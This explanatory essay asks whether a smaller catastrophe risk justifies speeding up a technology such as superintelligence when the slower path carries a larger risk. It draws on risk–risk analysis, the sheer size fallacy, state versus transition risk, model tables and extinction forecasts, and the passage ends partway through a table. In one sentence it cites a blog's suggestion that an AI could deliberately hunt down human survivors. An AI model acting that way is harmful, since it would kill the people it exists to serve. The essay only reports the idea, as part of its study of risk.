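# Does a smaller risk justify acceleration when the other path carries a larger one?

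## The argument and the terms it uses

People who want to speed up a dangerous technology sometimes grant that it could cause a catastrophe but argue that going without it, or getting it later, would leave another, greater danger in place. Debates about energy have long compared the hazards of nuclear power with those of fossil fuels in this way. Today the argument comes up mostly over advanced artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

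Comparisons of this kind belong to risk–risk analysis, in which analysts study what a protective measure makes worse as well as what it makes better. They call a danger created by the measure itself a countervailing risk. In *Five caveats for risk–risk analysis*, Hansson (2017) says that analysts should assess the risks an option may increase in the same way as the risks it may decrease. An advocate of acceleration who acknowledges both dangers has at least begun to do this.

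### The argument written out

Call the course of action with acceleration the fast path, and the one without it the slow path. The argument then has four lines:

1. The fast path carries a risk of catastrophe, *a*.
2. The slow path carries a risk of catastrophe, *b*.
3. *b* is larger than *a*.
4. Therefore society should accelerate.

Advocates differ mostly in what they include in *b*. It may consist of other extinction risks, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war, which a powerful new technology might end. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* comes close to this version (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans in every area). It concludes that AI risks of a few percent could quite easily be "a rational gamble for humanity", with the warning that any such figure is very speculative.

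Other advocates are thinking of disease and ageing, which will kill everyone now alive unless medicine improves enormously. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* already contained the idea. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on part of the book, lists the point that advanced technology may save people who would otherwise die within the century.

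Another argument for acceleration is that some other country or company will build the technology anyway, with less care or worse intentions, so the more responsible party should build it first. But the race behind this argument can also look like a source of the danger. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, links the race towards superintelligence to his own chances of reaching 65, and he finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

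### Five premises that usually go unsaid

Line 4 does not follow from the lines above it. To get there, an advocate needs five further premises:

- Acceleration removes the larger risk.
- Waiting would not lower the smaller risk.
- The two harms are equally bad.
- There are only two paths.
- The two estimates are comparable.

Each needs its own test, because evidence for one of them leaves the others open.

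One premise is that acceleration removes the larger risk. Someone may correctly believe that nuclear war is likelier than a catastrophe from AI and still have no reason to build AI faster. If AI does nothing to prevent nuclear war, building it faster adds a second danger without reducing the first. If AI would prevent some nuclear wars but not others, only the part of *b* that it removes counts in favour of acceleration. Testing this premise requires working out how the technology would reduce the danger people fear on the slow path, and how soon.

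Whether waiting would lower the smaller risk, *a*, depends on what people would do with the time. The risk varies with what the builders know about safety when they deploy the technology and how carefully they use it. A year of good safety research may cut *a*, a year without any may leave it unchanged, and a year in which the technology spreads to careless users may raise it. An advocate who quotes a single value for *a* has made an unstated assumption about whether waiting would lower it.

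Two risks with the same percentage can also differ in what would be lost. Extinction and old age would both end the lives of everyone now living, but only extinction would prevent future generations. On a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who already exist, the absence of those generations doesn't matter in itself. On an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist, it may be most of the loss. Data can't settle which view is right. How much risk is acceptable also depends on whose loss is counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* reaches the worrying result that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

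The assumption that there are only two paths is often the easiest to challenge. Hansson advises people facing an unsatisfactory trade-off between risks to look for innovative solutions that make it unnecessary. If the fear on the slow path is an engineered pandemic, better vaccines and stricter laboratory controls are possible solutions, and a government can pursue them without accelerating anything else. It might also speed up the medical uses of a technology while holding back the dangerous ones. An advocate of acceleration has to show that such mixed courses are unavailable or worse, which comparing *a* with *b* does not do.

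The last premise, comparability, can fail before anyone estimates a figure, because "risk" has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common technical senses, including the probability of an unwanted event and the expectation value, which is that probability multiplied by a measure of severity, often the number of deaths. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson 2005) gives the example of 200 deep-sea divers who each have a 0.1 percent chance of dying, which makes the expected number of deaths 0.2. Someone who compares the probability of an AI catastrophe with the expected deaths from pandemics is using "risk" in both senses, so the comparison doesn't show which risk is larger.

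Two probabilities may rest on quite different evidence. Hansson points out that accident statistics can show how often the airbag fails in a car model that has been on the road for years, but no such statistics exist for a new design. He wants analysts to distinguish expert estimates clearly from observed frequencies, partly because psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident in their estimates. Estimates of asteroid risk can draw on a record of past impacts, while estimates of the risk from superintelligence have no comparable record to draw on.

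### The sheer size fallacy

Long before the present debate about AI, philosophers of risk had identified a mistake that looks much like the acceleration argument. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, catalogued ten errors that are common in public debates about risk. He called one of them the sheer size fallacy. The climate scientist Curry (2013), in *Fallacies of risk*, reprints his account of it, which comes to this:

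1. People accept X.
2. Y is a smaller risk than X.
3. Therefore people should accept Y.

A factory owner who commits the fallacy tells the neighbours to put up with a chemical because it is less likely to kill them than lightning is. Even if the figures are correct, the neighbours are not choosing between the chemical and lightning. If they accept the chemical, they will face both risks. In Curry's excerpts, Hansson concludes that a comparison of risks can directly guide a decision only when the things compared are alternatives in that decision. For a pesticide, the useful comparison is with other pesticides or with ways of protecting crops that use none.

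The word "accept" can also mislead. People live with some large risks because they cannot escape them, and choose others for the sake of what comes with them. Neither gives anyone permission to expose them to the same amount of danger for another purpose. According to Hansson, people accept a risk together with its benefits and whatever else bears on the decision.

The converse fallacy is to argue that because people reject one risk, they should reject any larger one. A regulator may consistently ban a food dye over a tiny risk of cancer and license a chemotherapy drug that carries a larger one, since the drug may save the patient and the dye only colours sweets. Opponents of acceleration can commit this fallacy as easily as advocates can commit the other. If they point out that society refuses far smaller risks from, say, nuclear reactors, they also have to consider what would be lost by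 refusing to accelerate.

Both errors rest on the idea that the size of a risk determines whether it is acceptable. Ordinary practice contradicts this. Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues, in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*, observe that society accepts professional boxing but would not tolerate a bus service that injured people as often. They add that people are generally much more willing to accept a risk they have chosen than one outside their control or knowledge.

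Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives a harder case. Gas is leaking in the machine-room of a chemical factory, and only one person is competent to repair it. If the managers send him in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. If they release the gas outside instead, each of 10,000 people nearby runs a one in a thousand risk of being poisoned. Judged by size alone, sending him in is clearly better, with 0.9 expected deaths against ten. Hansson holds that a rational manager may still refuse, because it would be unfair to the repairman and would infringe his rights. Many people would send him in anyway, and the example does not prove them wrong, but it shows that they need a moral premise as well as the arithmetic. Expected deaths don't distinguish between risks that are, in Hansson's phrase, "taken, run, or imposed".

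The acceleration argument is clearly better than the factory owner's in one respect, because its two risks belong to rival options. A society that takes the fast path does not also take the slow one, so comparing *a* with *b* is relevant. This advantage depends on acceleration reducing *b*. If it does not, the larger danger is like the lightning, present whatever anyone decides, and the argument commits the sheer size fallacy.

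A larger risk on the other path is relevant to the decision but does not settle it. Hansson insists that a decision should consider every type of advantage and disadvantage, not only the risks. He also allows decision-makers to give more weight to the direct effects of their decisions than to indirect and uncertain ones, particularly when those lie outside their area of responsibility. For a laboratory, a disaster caused by its own system is a direct effect, while a pandemic that the system might have prevented is much less direct. Someone who reasons this way could decline the fast path even if *a* is somewhat smaller than *b*. Strict consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, would object that a death counts the same either way. Hansson's caveat does not answer that objection and shows only that choosing the smaller risk is a moral position that needs defending.

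### Risks that build up and risks of making a change

A probability of catastrophe means little without the period it covers, since a two percent chance this year is a much greater danger than a two percent chance over this century. Analysts therefore often use a hazard rate, the chance of the event per unit of time given that it has not happened yet. Nuclear engineers, for instance, state the odds of an accident per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year.

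One of Hansson's examples is a safety valve with a 1 in 500 chance of failing during a year. Suppose that this rate stays constant, which is optimistic for a valve. Adding it up over a hundred years gives a cumulative risk of 0.2. That total determines the valve's chance of lasting the century, which is about 82 percent, leaving an 18 percent chance that it fails at some point. This is slightly less than 20 percent because a valve that failed in year 30 can't fail again in year 60.

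A state risk accumulates for as long as one stays in a dangerous condition, while a transition risk comes from making a change, such as deploying a new technology. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example of a state risk. Unless someone learns to deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one does so by 2029. The distinction seems to come from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which calls a transition risk a "step risk", though EA Forum traces an earlier mention to the philosopher Nick Beckstead in 2013. "Transition risk" is the philosopher Toby Ord's term, used in *The Precipice* (2020).

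Suppose an untreated illness kills 3 percent of surviving patients each year, and an operation permanently cures it but kills 6 percent of patients on the table. The illness is a state risk and the operation is a transition risk. The operation is more dangerous over one year, but extending the period to ten years makes the illness much more dangerous, since it kills about 26 percent of untreated patients in that time.

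Each year of delay also adds another 3 percent risk from the illness, whereas the 6 percent risk from surgery does not grow just because time passes. It may fall if surgeons improve, or rise if the patient weakens. According to EA Forum, there is therefore always a reason to end state risks as soon as possible, but no presumption for or against postponing a transition. Fitch, interviewing Ord about his book, put it more simply, saying that state risks call for speed and transition risks for management that is as sustainable as possible. That rule of thumb is attractive but goes beyond the definitions, because delaying some transitions does not make them any safer.

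Many state risks are natural, and many transition risks are human-made, with AI perhaps the clearest case. But some state risks are human-made too. People built the world's nuclear arsenals, and the danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the arsenals do. In the versions of the acceleration argument that concern other extinction risks or ageing, *b* is a state risk. It is part of the background risk, the hazard from other causes that continues while the new technology is not yet in use, and *a* is the transition risk that someone proposes to take in order to end *b*. In the rival version, *b* is also largely a transition risk, because it comes from someone else making the same change.

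### Whether, when and how fast

"Accelerate" can answer several questions that a patient would keep separate: whether to have the operation at all, when to have it, and how quickly the surgeon should work. The comparison of 6 percent with 26 percent bears on the first. It is a good reason to have surgery at some point rather than live with the illness for ten years, but a poor reason to have it tomorrow. Waiting makes sense for as long as it reduces the risk of the operation by more than the illness adds in the meantime, and the two totals don't show how long that is.

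Advocates of delay also make a mistake about timing. Hansson's list, in Curry's excerpts, includes a delay fallacy, the argument that people should decide nothing now because they will know more if they wait. That premise is true at every stage of every decision, so it would justify waiting forever, while the problem may be getting worse. Research can't resolve some uncertainties soon enough to be useful, and new results can raise new doubts.

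When a transition starts and how fast it proceeds are separate questions. A society can start early and spread the transition over decades, or wait decades and then rush it. EA Forum distinguishes postponing a transition from prolonging it. The word "acceleration" blurs this distinction because it can mean an earlier start, quicker technical progress, or a shorter interval between the first working system and its use everywhere. An argument for one of these may not support the others. For example, a good reason to start sooner may not be a reason to move faster once the transition is under way.

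## Compare whole courses of action

A patient deciding whether to have an operation is choosing between two courses of action, each with several dangers. The operation may leave part of the illness behind, and going home may lead to emergency surgery a year later. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, applies the same reasoning to technological hazards and concludes that a question about acceptable risk is always a decision problem, meaning a choice between alternatives. The book *Acceptable risk* (Fischhoff and others, 1981) is the usual reference for the idea that people accept options rather than risks.

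In a later article also called *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) wants people to weigh a technology's risks together with its benefits, as Hansson does. He also challenges the idea that some risks are too small to matter.

The 1980 report also warns that how people define a problem, especially which options and consequences they consider, often controls the decision. In the acceleration argument, whoever lists the options strongly influences which one people choose.

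Each path in that argument involves at least two risks. The fast path carries the technology's own danger, plus whatever part of the larger risk the technology fails to remove. The slow path carries the larger risk for as long as it lasts, plus what remains of the smaller one, since someone may still deploy the technology later or elsewhere. An advocate who compares only *a* with *b* treats the other two risks as zero, usually without saying so.

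### Now, in ten years, or never

Suppose, using invented figures, that deploying a technology today carries a 5 percent transition risk. Other causes carry a 10 percent risk of extinction over the next century, at a constant hazard rate, and they stop mattering once the technology works. Humanity then has about a 98.95 percent chance of surviving any decade, because ten such decades in a row give a 90 percent chance.

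| Course of action | Risk from other causes before deployment | Transition risk | Chance of surviving the century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0% | 5% | 95.0% |
| Deploy in ten years, no safer | 1.05% | 5% | 94.0% |
| Deploy in ten years, slightly safer | 1.05% | 4% | 95.0% |
| Deploy in ten years, much safer | 1.05% | 2% | 97.0% |
| Never deploy | 10% (whole century) | 0% | 90.0% |

If the only choices are now and never, the argument for acceleration holds, because deploying now gives a 95 percent chance of survival and never deploying gives 90 percent. The ten-year rows add the option of waiting, which multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9895. Waiting therefore beats deploying now if 0.9895 × (1 − new transition risk) is greater than 0.95, which requires a new risk below about 4.0 percent. Society should wait only if a decade of safety work can remove roughly a fifth or more of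 the transition risk.

The right figure for judging a ten-year delay is the 1.05 percent risk of going without the technology for ten years. The 10 percent figure is the risk of going without it for a hundred years, which nobody who proposes a ten-year delay is suggesting. The question is whether the delay reduces the transition risk by at least 1.05 percentage points.

One way to see the mistake is to lengthen the period from one century to two while keeping the hazard rate the same. The risk of never deploying rises from 10 to 19 percent, but a ten-year delay still costs 1.05 percent. So an advocate can make *b* look much larger just by choosing a longer period, without adding anything to the case for deploying now instead of ten years from now. (Ten years is only an example, and the best delay depends on how quickly the transition risk falls.)

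The two entries people tend to leave out can matter as much as the timing. Suppose the technology removes only half of the hazard from other causes. Deploying now then gives a 90.1 percent chance of surviving the century, practically the same as never deploying. A ten-year delay also adds less risk, about 0.5 percent, because it only leaves in place the hazard that the technology would have removed during those ten years.

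The last row of the table assumes that, on the slow path, the technology is never deployed. If a ban holds for thirty years and someone then deploys the technology at the original 5 percent risk, the chance of survival is about 92 percent. If the technology has meanwhile reached careless people and the risk has doubled, the chance is about 87 percent, lower than in any row of the table. A campaigner for a permanent ban should therefore say how long it would last and what would follow if it failed.

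*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 course project, compares the risk of building superintelligence now with the risk of waiting another year. Its author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe (extinction, or a disaster of similar permanence), and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. For the risk of waiting, the project uses Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* of about 1 in 1,000 per century for nuclear war and about 1 in 30 this century for engineered pandemics. Even the pandemic risk averages only about 0.03 percentage points a year, so on these numbers waiting removes far more risk than it adds.

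This conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumed fall of one point a year, which the author calls very uncertain. If a year of research lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a point, engineered pandemics alone would be a reason to hurry. The yearly average may also be misleading. The author counts engineered pandemics among the dangers of future technologies, so much of that risk could arrive in a few bad years rather than evenly over the century. Still, the comparison is right to consider the same year of delay on both sides.

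### Side effects and who bears them

Regulators met the problem of incomplete lists long before anyone applied it to AI. Graham and Wiener, in their book *Risk versus Risk* (1995), deal with it through risk–risk analysis, which they call risk tradeoff analysis. They start from the target risk, which is the danger a measure aims to reduce, and sort the countervailing risks by whether they are of the same type as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. This gives four kinds:

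- Risk offset (same type, same people). After regulators banned cyclamates, artificial sweeteners suspected of causing cancer, consumers turned to saccharin, which raised a cancer worry of its own.
- Risk substitution (different type, same people). A flame retardant called Tris protected children in their pyjamas from fire but increased their risk of some cancers.
- Risk transfer (same type, different people). Stripping asbestos out of a school may spare the pupils a small exposure and give the removal workers a larger one.
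- Risk transformation (different type, different people). Cleaning up a toxic waste site lowers the neighbours' risk of disease, while the workers may have accidents.

Acceleration can belong to more than one of these. A technology that might end pandemics but might also cause human extinction replaces one risk of death with another for much the same people. If the aim is to save the living from old age, then at least on the impersonal view, the danger also falls on future generations who would have gained nothing from the cure.

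Airbags show why a policy's benefits and harms should be broken down by component. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites the US road-safety regulator's count up to early 1997. Driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. The combined total of 1,664 lives saved and 51 lost strongly favors the airbag requirement, but it hides a large difference between the two sides. Driver-side airbags saved about 79 people for each person they killed, and passenger-side airbags saved about five. A regulator who votes on "airbags" as a single item has no chance to consider whether the passenger side needs a different rule. "Accelerating AI" also groups different things together, since it can cover drug discovery, weapons and systems that do AI research.

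Wiener adds that the countervailing risk from cleaning up a waste site is the difference between the danger workers face there and the danger they would have faced in other jobs. Similarly, an opponent of acceleration should count against the fast path only the AI danger that would not have arisen otherwise.

He also warns that people exaggerate some of these tradeoffs, and he is almost sure that three decades of risk regulation had, overall, done more good than harm. Whipple likewise grants in *Redistributing Risk*, an early article on the subject, that many, if not most, protective measures work without conspicuously shifting risk. A hypothetical countervailing risk is a reason to investigate, but it becomes a reason to reject a measure only once someone has shown that it is large enough.

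In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), the legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz raised a more basic objection, that analysts using the method look for harmful side effects and overlook helpful ones. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide from cars, for example, were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies against greenhouse gases also cut ordinary air pollution. Counting only the side risks biases an analysis against regulation, and Rascoff and Revesz think that review by the courts and the White House makes the bias worse. They want agencies to look for both side risks and side benefits.

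One of their court cases concerns ozone near the ground, which damages lungs but also screens out some ultraviolet light. Opponents of a stricter ozone standard argued that the Environmental Protection Agency had ignored the extra skin cancers and cataracts that reducing ozone might cause. A federal appeals court agreed that the agency had to consider them, and Judge Stephen Williams called it "bizarre" to look at only half of a substance's health effects. The agency then did so and judged the extra harm negligible compared with the standard's benefits. The court was surely right to want both kinds of effect considered, but Rascoff and Revesz complain that nobody presses as hard for agencies to count the effects that favour regulation.

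In the debate over acceleration, the bias can run in either direction, depending on which path people see as the intervention. Someone who sees a pause as the intervention will look for its side risks, such as a pandemic that AI might have stopped, and may overlook a side benefit, such as governments improving laboratory security during the pause. Someone who sees acceleration as the intervention may count the possible catastrophe and forget the medicines it could bring. Giving each course its own row helps because neither is then treated as the default.

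No list of effects will be complete. Wiener advises weighing the effort of further analysis against the harm from the mistakes it would prevent. In practice, an effect belongs on the list if it could change the ranking. Ord puts all natural extinction risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would move the figures in the table by a hundredth of a percentage point, so an analyst can leave them out. A one in five chance that a ban collapses could change the ranking, so it should be included.

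### Why precaution doesn't choose a path

Some opponents of acceleration want to avoid this comparison by appealing to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. A strong version appears in the Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

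Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance. In the cases where people want to use it, every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a regulator who applied it consistently would have to forbid them all. In the example above, it would rule out deploying now because of the 5 percent risk, never deploying because of the 10 percent risk, and waiting ten years because that carries some of each.

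Sunstein then argues that the principle seems helpful only because people overlook half of the risks, and he gives psychological reasons why they do. People dislike a loss much more than they like a gain of the same size, so they notice what they might lose to a new technology more readily than the cures they would miss without it. Many also believe that nature is basically kind, so they see human inventions as the main source of danger. And when people concentrate on a single problem, they tend to neglect the effects of their remedy on everything else.

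These habits of mind can mislead advocates of acceleration too. Sunstein notes that people pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. Someone who has just lived through a pandemic may therefore overestimate the background risk, and then describe rushing a technology expected to end pandemics as precaution.

Sunstein's argument applies to the strong precautionary principle, though, and has much less force against milder versions, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. Sunstein accepts that a small chance of disaster can justify expensive protection. He also doesn't show that all paths are equally dangerous, so a person who thinks acceleration is much riskier can still oppose it, but will have to defend that estimate rather than simply appeal to precaution.

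### Looking for a third option

Once every course has its own row, people can add rows for other courses. Wiener uses what he calls a risk protection frontier to show why this is worth doing. The frontier is a curve of the best combinations of protection against two dangers that society can achieve with its present means. Making passenger airbags less powerful moves society along the curve, so that fewer children die but more adults do. A "smart" airbag moves the whole curve outward by giving more protection against both dangers, which Wiener calls a "risk-superior" improvement.

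An obvious alternative to acceleration is to reduce the larger risk directly. If direct measures, such as vaccines and arms agreements, could together halve the hazard from other causes in the original example, never deploying the technology would give a 94.9 percent chance of surviving the century, almost as good as the 95 percent from deploying now. A ten-year delay would carry a risk of about 0.5 percent instead of 1.05 percent, and waiting would be the better choice if the transition risk fell below 4.5 percent instead of 4.0 percent.

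These measures would make waiting safer, but they wouldn't improve the chance of surviving if society deployed the technology today, since the example assumes that the other causes would then stop mattering at once. They therefore weaken the case for hurrying, though not the case for eventually using the technology, and they would still protect people if the technology didn't work.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives similar advice, though it estimates a much higher danger from AI. Whatever the right date for superintelligence, the paper recommends working on AI safety and governance and reducing every other source of existential risk, partly by favouring protective technologies over dangerous ones.

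Looking at how the technology is supposed to remove the larger risk can also suggest alternatives. If the hope is that a superintelligence would design vaccines within days of an outbreak, a narrower system built for biology might do much of the same work. Governments could start with inspections if the hope is that it would monitor every laboratory in the world.

Other options reduce the smaller risk. More safety research can come from higher spending as well as from delay. Suppose a well-funded effort could halve the 5 percent transition risk in two years. The background risk over that time would be about 0.2 percent, so the chance of survival would be 97.3 percent. That is higher than the chance from deploying now, or from waiting ten years for a transition risk of 2 percent.

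Third options need the same scrutiny as the first two. When Wiener was writing in the late 1990s, smart airbags still had to be developed, and regulators had to decide about the airbags already in cars. A third option can also add risks of its own, as vaccine research can when it brings dangerous pathogens into more laboratories. Critics who assume that governments could halve the risk of pandemics, like advocates who assume that AI would end it, need evidence that their approach would work and some idea of when.

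### Several catastrophes at once

People who look for direct measures are likely to find several, perhaps one against pandemics, one against nuclear terrorism and one against a climate catastrophe. In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that it can be a mistake to judge each measure separately and adopt all those that are worth their cost, even when every estimate is correct.

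In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless society averts them. Each would halve consumption at that date. Averting either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and at that date. Without any catastrophe or spending to avert one, consumption would be 1 in both periods. They measure welfare as −(1/consumption today + 1/consumption later), so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer. Welfare is always negative, and values closer to zero are better.

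| Policy | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would be willing to give up 40 percent of consumption to avert either catastrophe if it did nothing about the other. Averting each one costs 35 percent, so both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet the best policy is to avert exactly one, and because they are identical, it doesn't matter which.

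This is because the first project makes the second less worthwhile. Paying for the first leaves people poorer today, so they feel any further sacrifice more. It also leaves them better off later than they would have been, so the second rescue is worth less to them. Society would pay 60 percent of consumption to avert both catastrophes, not 80. For someone who has already given up 40 percent, the extra 20 points are about 33 percent of what is left, which is less than the 35 percent the second project costs.

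The threat of one catastrophe can also raise the amount society would pay to avert another. Society would pay 33 percent to avert one of the catastrophes if it were the only threat, but 40 percent if the other threatened too, because the future would look poorer and whatever people could save for it would be more valuable.

Martin and Pindyck then build a fuller model in which catastrophes of several kinds strike at random, can happen more than once, and permanently reduce consumption each time. They sum up the main result as "benefits add, costs multiply". To state it, they convert both sides into effects on welfare. If *w* is the share of consumption society would give up to avert a catastrophe, *τ* is the share it would actually have to give up, and *η* measures how sharply a loss hurts more as people get poorer, then for *η* above 1

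*B* = (1 − *w*)^(1−*η*) − 1 and *K* = (1 − *τ*)^(1−*η*) − 1.

The best set of projects maximizes (1 + the sum of the *B*s) divided by the product of the (1 + *K*)s. A single project is worth doing if its benefit, *B*, exceeds its cost, *K*. But if society is already going to avert catastrophe 1, it should avert catastrophe 2 only if *B*₂/*K*₂ is greater than 1 + *B*₁, so the larger the benefit of the first project, the higher the second project's ratio of benefit to cost must be.

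In one of their cases, society would pay 60 percent of consumption to avert the first catastrophe and 20 percent to avert the second, and averting the second would cost only 10 percent. With *η* at 3, the second project's ratio of benefit to cost is about 2.4, well below the hurdle of 6.25. After the first project, averting the second catastrophe is worth only 4.3 percent of the remaining consumption, which is less than the 10 percent it would cost, so society should not avert it.

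Starting with the worst catastrophe can also lead to the wrong policy. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes, where the benefit of averting the first is far above its cost and the other two are only moderately good value. If society could avert just one, it should choose the first. Averting all three would be better still, but the best policy is to avert only the second and third. In general, a planner has to compare every combination, and seven catastrophes have 128. The planner can, however, rule out any project that fails the ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, because it never belongs in the best combination.

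How far this applies to the acceleration argument depends on what the measures cost. The effect comes from projects large enough to make a whole society noticeably richer or poorer, or from a great many smaller ones. Martin and Pindyck find that the ordinary test works well when projects are few and small. Inspecting laboratories would cost a tiny share of national income, so a government can judge it more or less on its own merits. A government can't judge a decades-long halt to a technology that would have made everyone much richer in the same way, because the halt would change how much people could afford to spend on every other danger.

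The catastrophes in the model also leave survivors, who are poorer and so value protection more, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Removing a 10 percent risk of extinction adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival if nothing else threatens humanity, but only five if another danger has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone anyway. Other dangers therefore raise the value of averting a catastrophe in the model but lower the value of averting extinction. In both cases, the value of removing one risk depends on what happens to the rest.

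Martin and Pindyck's result can also support the case for acceleration. If benefits add and costs multiply, one measure that averted several catastrophes at a single cost would have an advantage over a separate project against each. Advocates hope that superintelligence would be such a measure. To make their case, they would have to count its transition risk against it and compare it with the best affordable combination of direct measures, which might deliberately leave some dangers unaddressed.

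## Put the two risk estimates on the same footing

The 5 percent and 10 percent risks in the table of invented figures could be compared directly because both were chances of extinction within the same century. Published estimates rarely match in this way, so an analyst first has to check that they cover the same period and outcome, rest on the same policy assumptions, and don't both include the same danger.

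The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much these checks matter, because the same people made forecasts for several dangers, dates and degrees of harm. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts over periods of up to about two years. Participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams, revised them and competed for prizes for persuasive written reasons. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward its accuracy, so for distant dates the institute rewarded participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts.

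### Period, outcome and policy

In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median estimates of extinction risk. Whether they considered AI or nuclear war the larger risk depended on the date. They thought nuclear war was ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001 percent against 0.0001 percent), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it by 2100 (0.38 percent against 0.074 percent).

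Converting an estimate from one period to another can also introduce errors. If the hazard rate were constant, the risk up to 2100 would be roughly ten times the risk up to 2030. But the superforecasters' estimate for nuclear war is 74 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, and their estimate for AI is 3,800 times as high. Dividing a century's risk by ten may therefore give a poor estimate for the next decade.

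Which risk is larger can also depend on the outcome being measured. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and the superforecasters put the chance of one by 2100 at 4 percent for nuclear war and 2.13 percent for AI. For extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, they ranked AI above nuclear war. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests that this is because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts, while an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. On these figures, an advocate who calls nuclear war the larger risk is right only if the outcome is catastrophe rather than extinction.

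Broader terms cause the same problem. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper, cites three famous estimates for this century: Ord's one in six for existential catastrophe, the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 percent for the collapse of civilisation, and a 2008 Oxford conference's median of 19 percent for extinction. Because these are different outcomes, nobody can rank the estimates as they stand. People in the AI industry often quote a "p(doom)", their personal estimate of the chance of an AI disaster. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean literal extinction and others include collapse.

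Estimates also depend on what people expect governments and companies to do. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. With business as usual, they gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With cost-effective safety measures, only five stayed above 10 percent. The study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, so these figures aren't comparable to forecasts of extinction. Advocates of acceleration can decide much of the comparison in advance by assuming careful AI companies on the fast path and careless governments on the slow path, and opponents can do so by assuming the reverse.

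Most AI forecasts also assume that AGI may never arrive. A forecaster who thinks AGI is unlikely will give a low figure for AI risk, even if they think AGI would be very dangerous. Someone deciding whether to build AGI needs an estimate that assumes it arrives. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume AGI by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts raised theirs from 2 to 6 percent.

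### The same danger on both sides

Suppose an advocate puts the risk from AI at 3 percent and the risk from pandemics at 4 percent. Both figures include the same 1.5 percent risk of a pandemic that terrorists could create only with the help of advanced AI. Nobody has that AI on the slow path, so the pandemic risk there is 2.5 percent. The fast path still carries a 3 percent risk, so it is more dangerous. If existing AI systems could already help the terrorists, the 1.5 percent would count once on each path.

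People disagree about which risks count as AI risks. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about global catastrophes, defined as the death of more than 10 percent of people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that some participants argued AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others treated non-AI routes as substantial dangers in their own right. The first group will attribute more of the total risk to AI, even if both groups expect the same disasters.

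### Which danger strikes first

Extinction can happen only once, so a forecast that a pandemic will cause it is also a forecast that nothing else will cause it first. Statisticians use the term "competing risks" for dangers that can pre-empt one another. A 90-year-old man with a slow-growing cancer will probably die of something else, but if doctors could prevent every other cause of death, the cancer might well kill him.

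Suppose, with deliberately large figures, that AI has a 50 percent chance of ending humanity before 2070. Suppose also that if humanity survives to 2070, an engineered pandemic has a 60 percent chance of ending it by 2100. Humanity has only a 50 percent chance of reaching 2070, so the overall probability that a pandemic ends it is 30 percent.

| Policy | AI ends humanity | Pandemic ends humanity | Humanity survives |
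|---|---|---|---|
| Remove neither risk | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Remove the AI risk | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Remove the pandemic risk | 50% | 0% | 50% |

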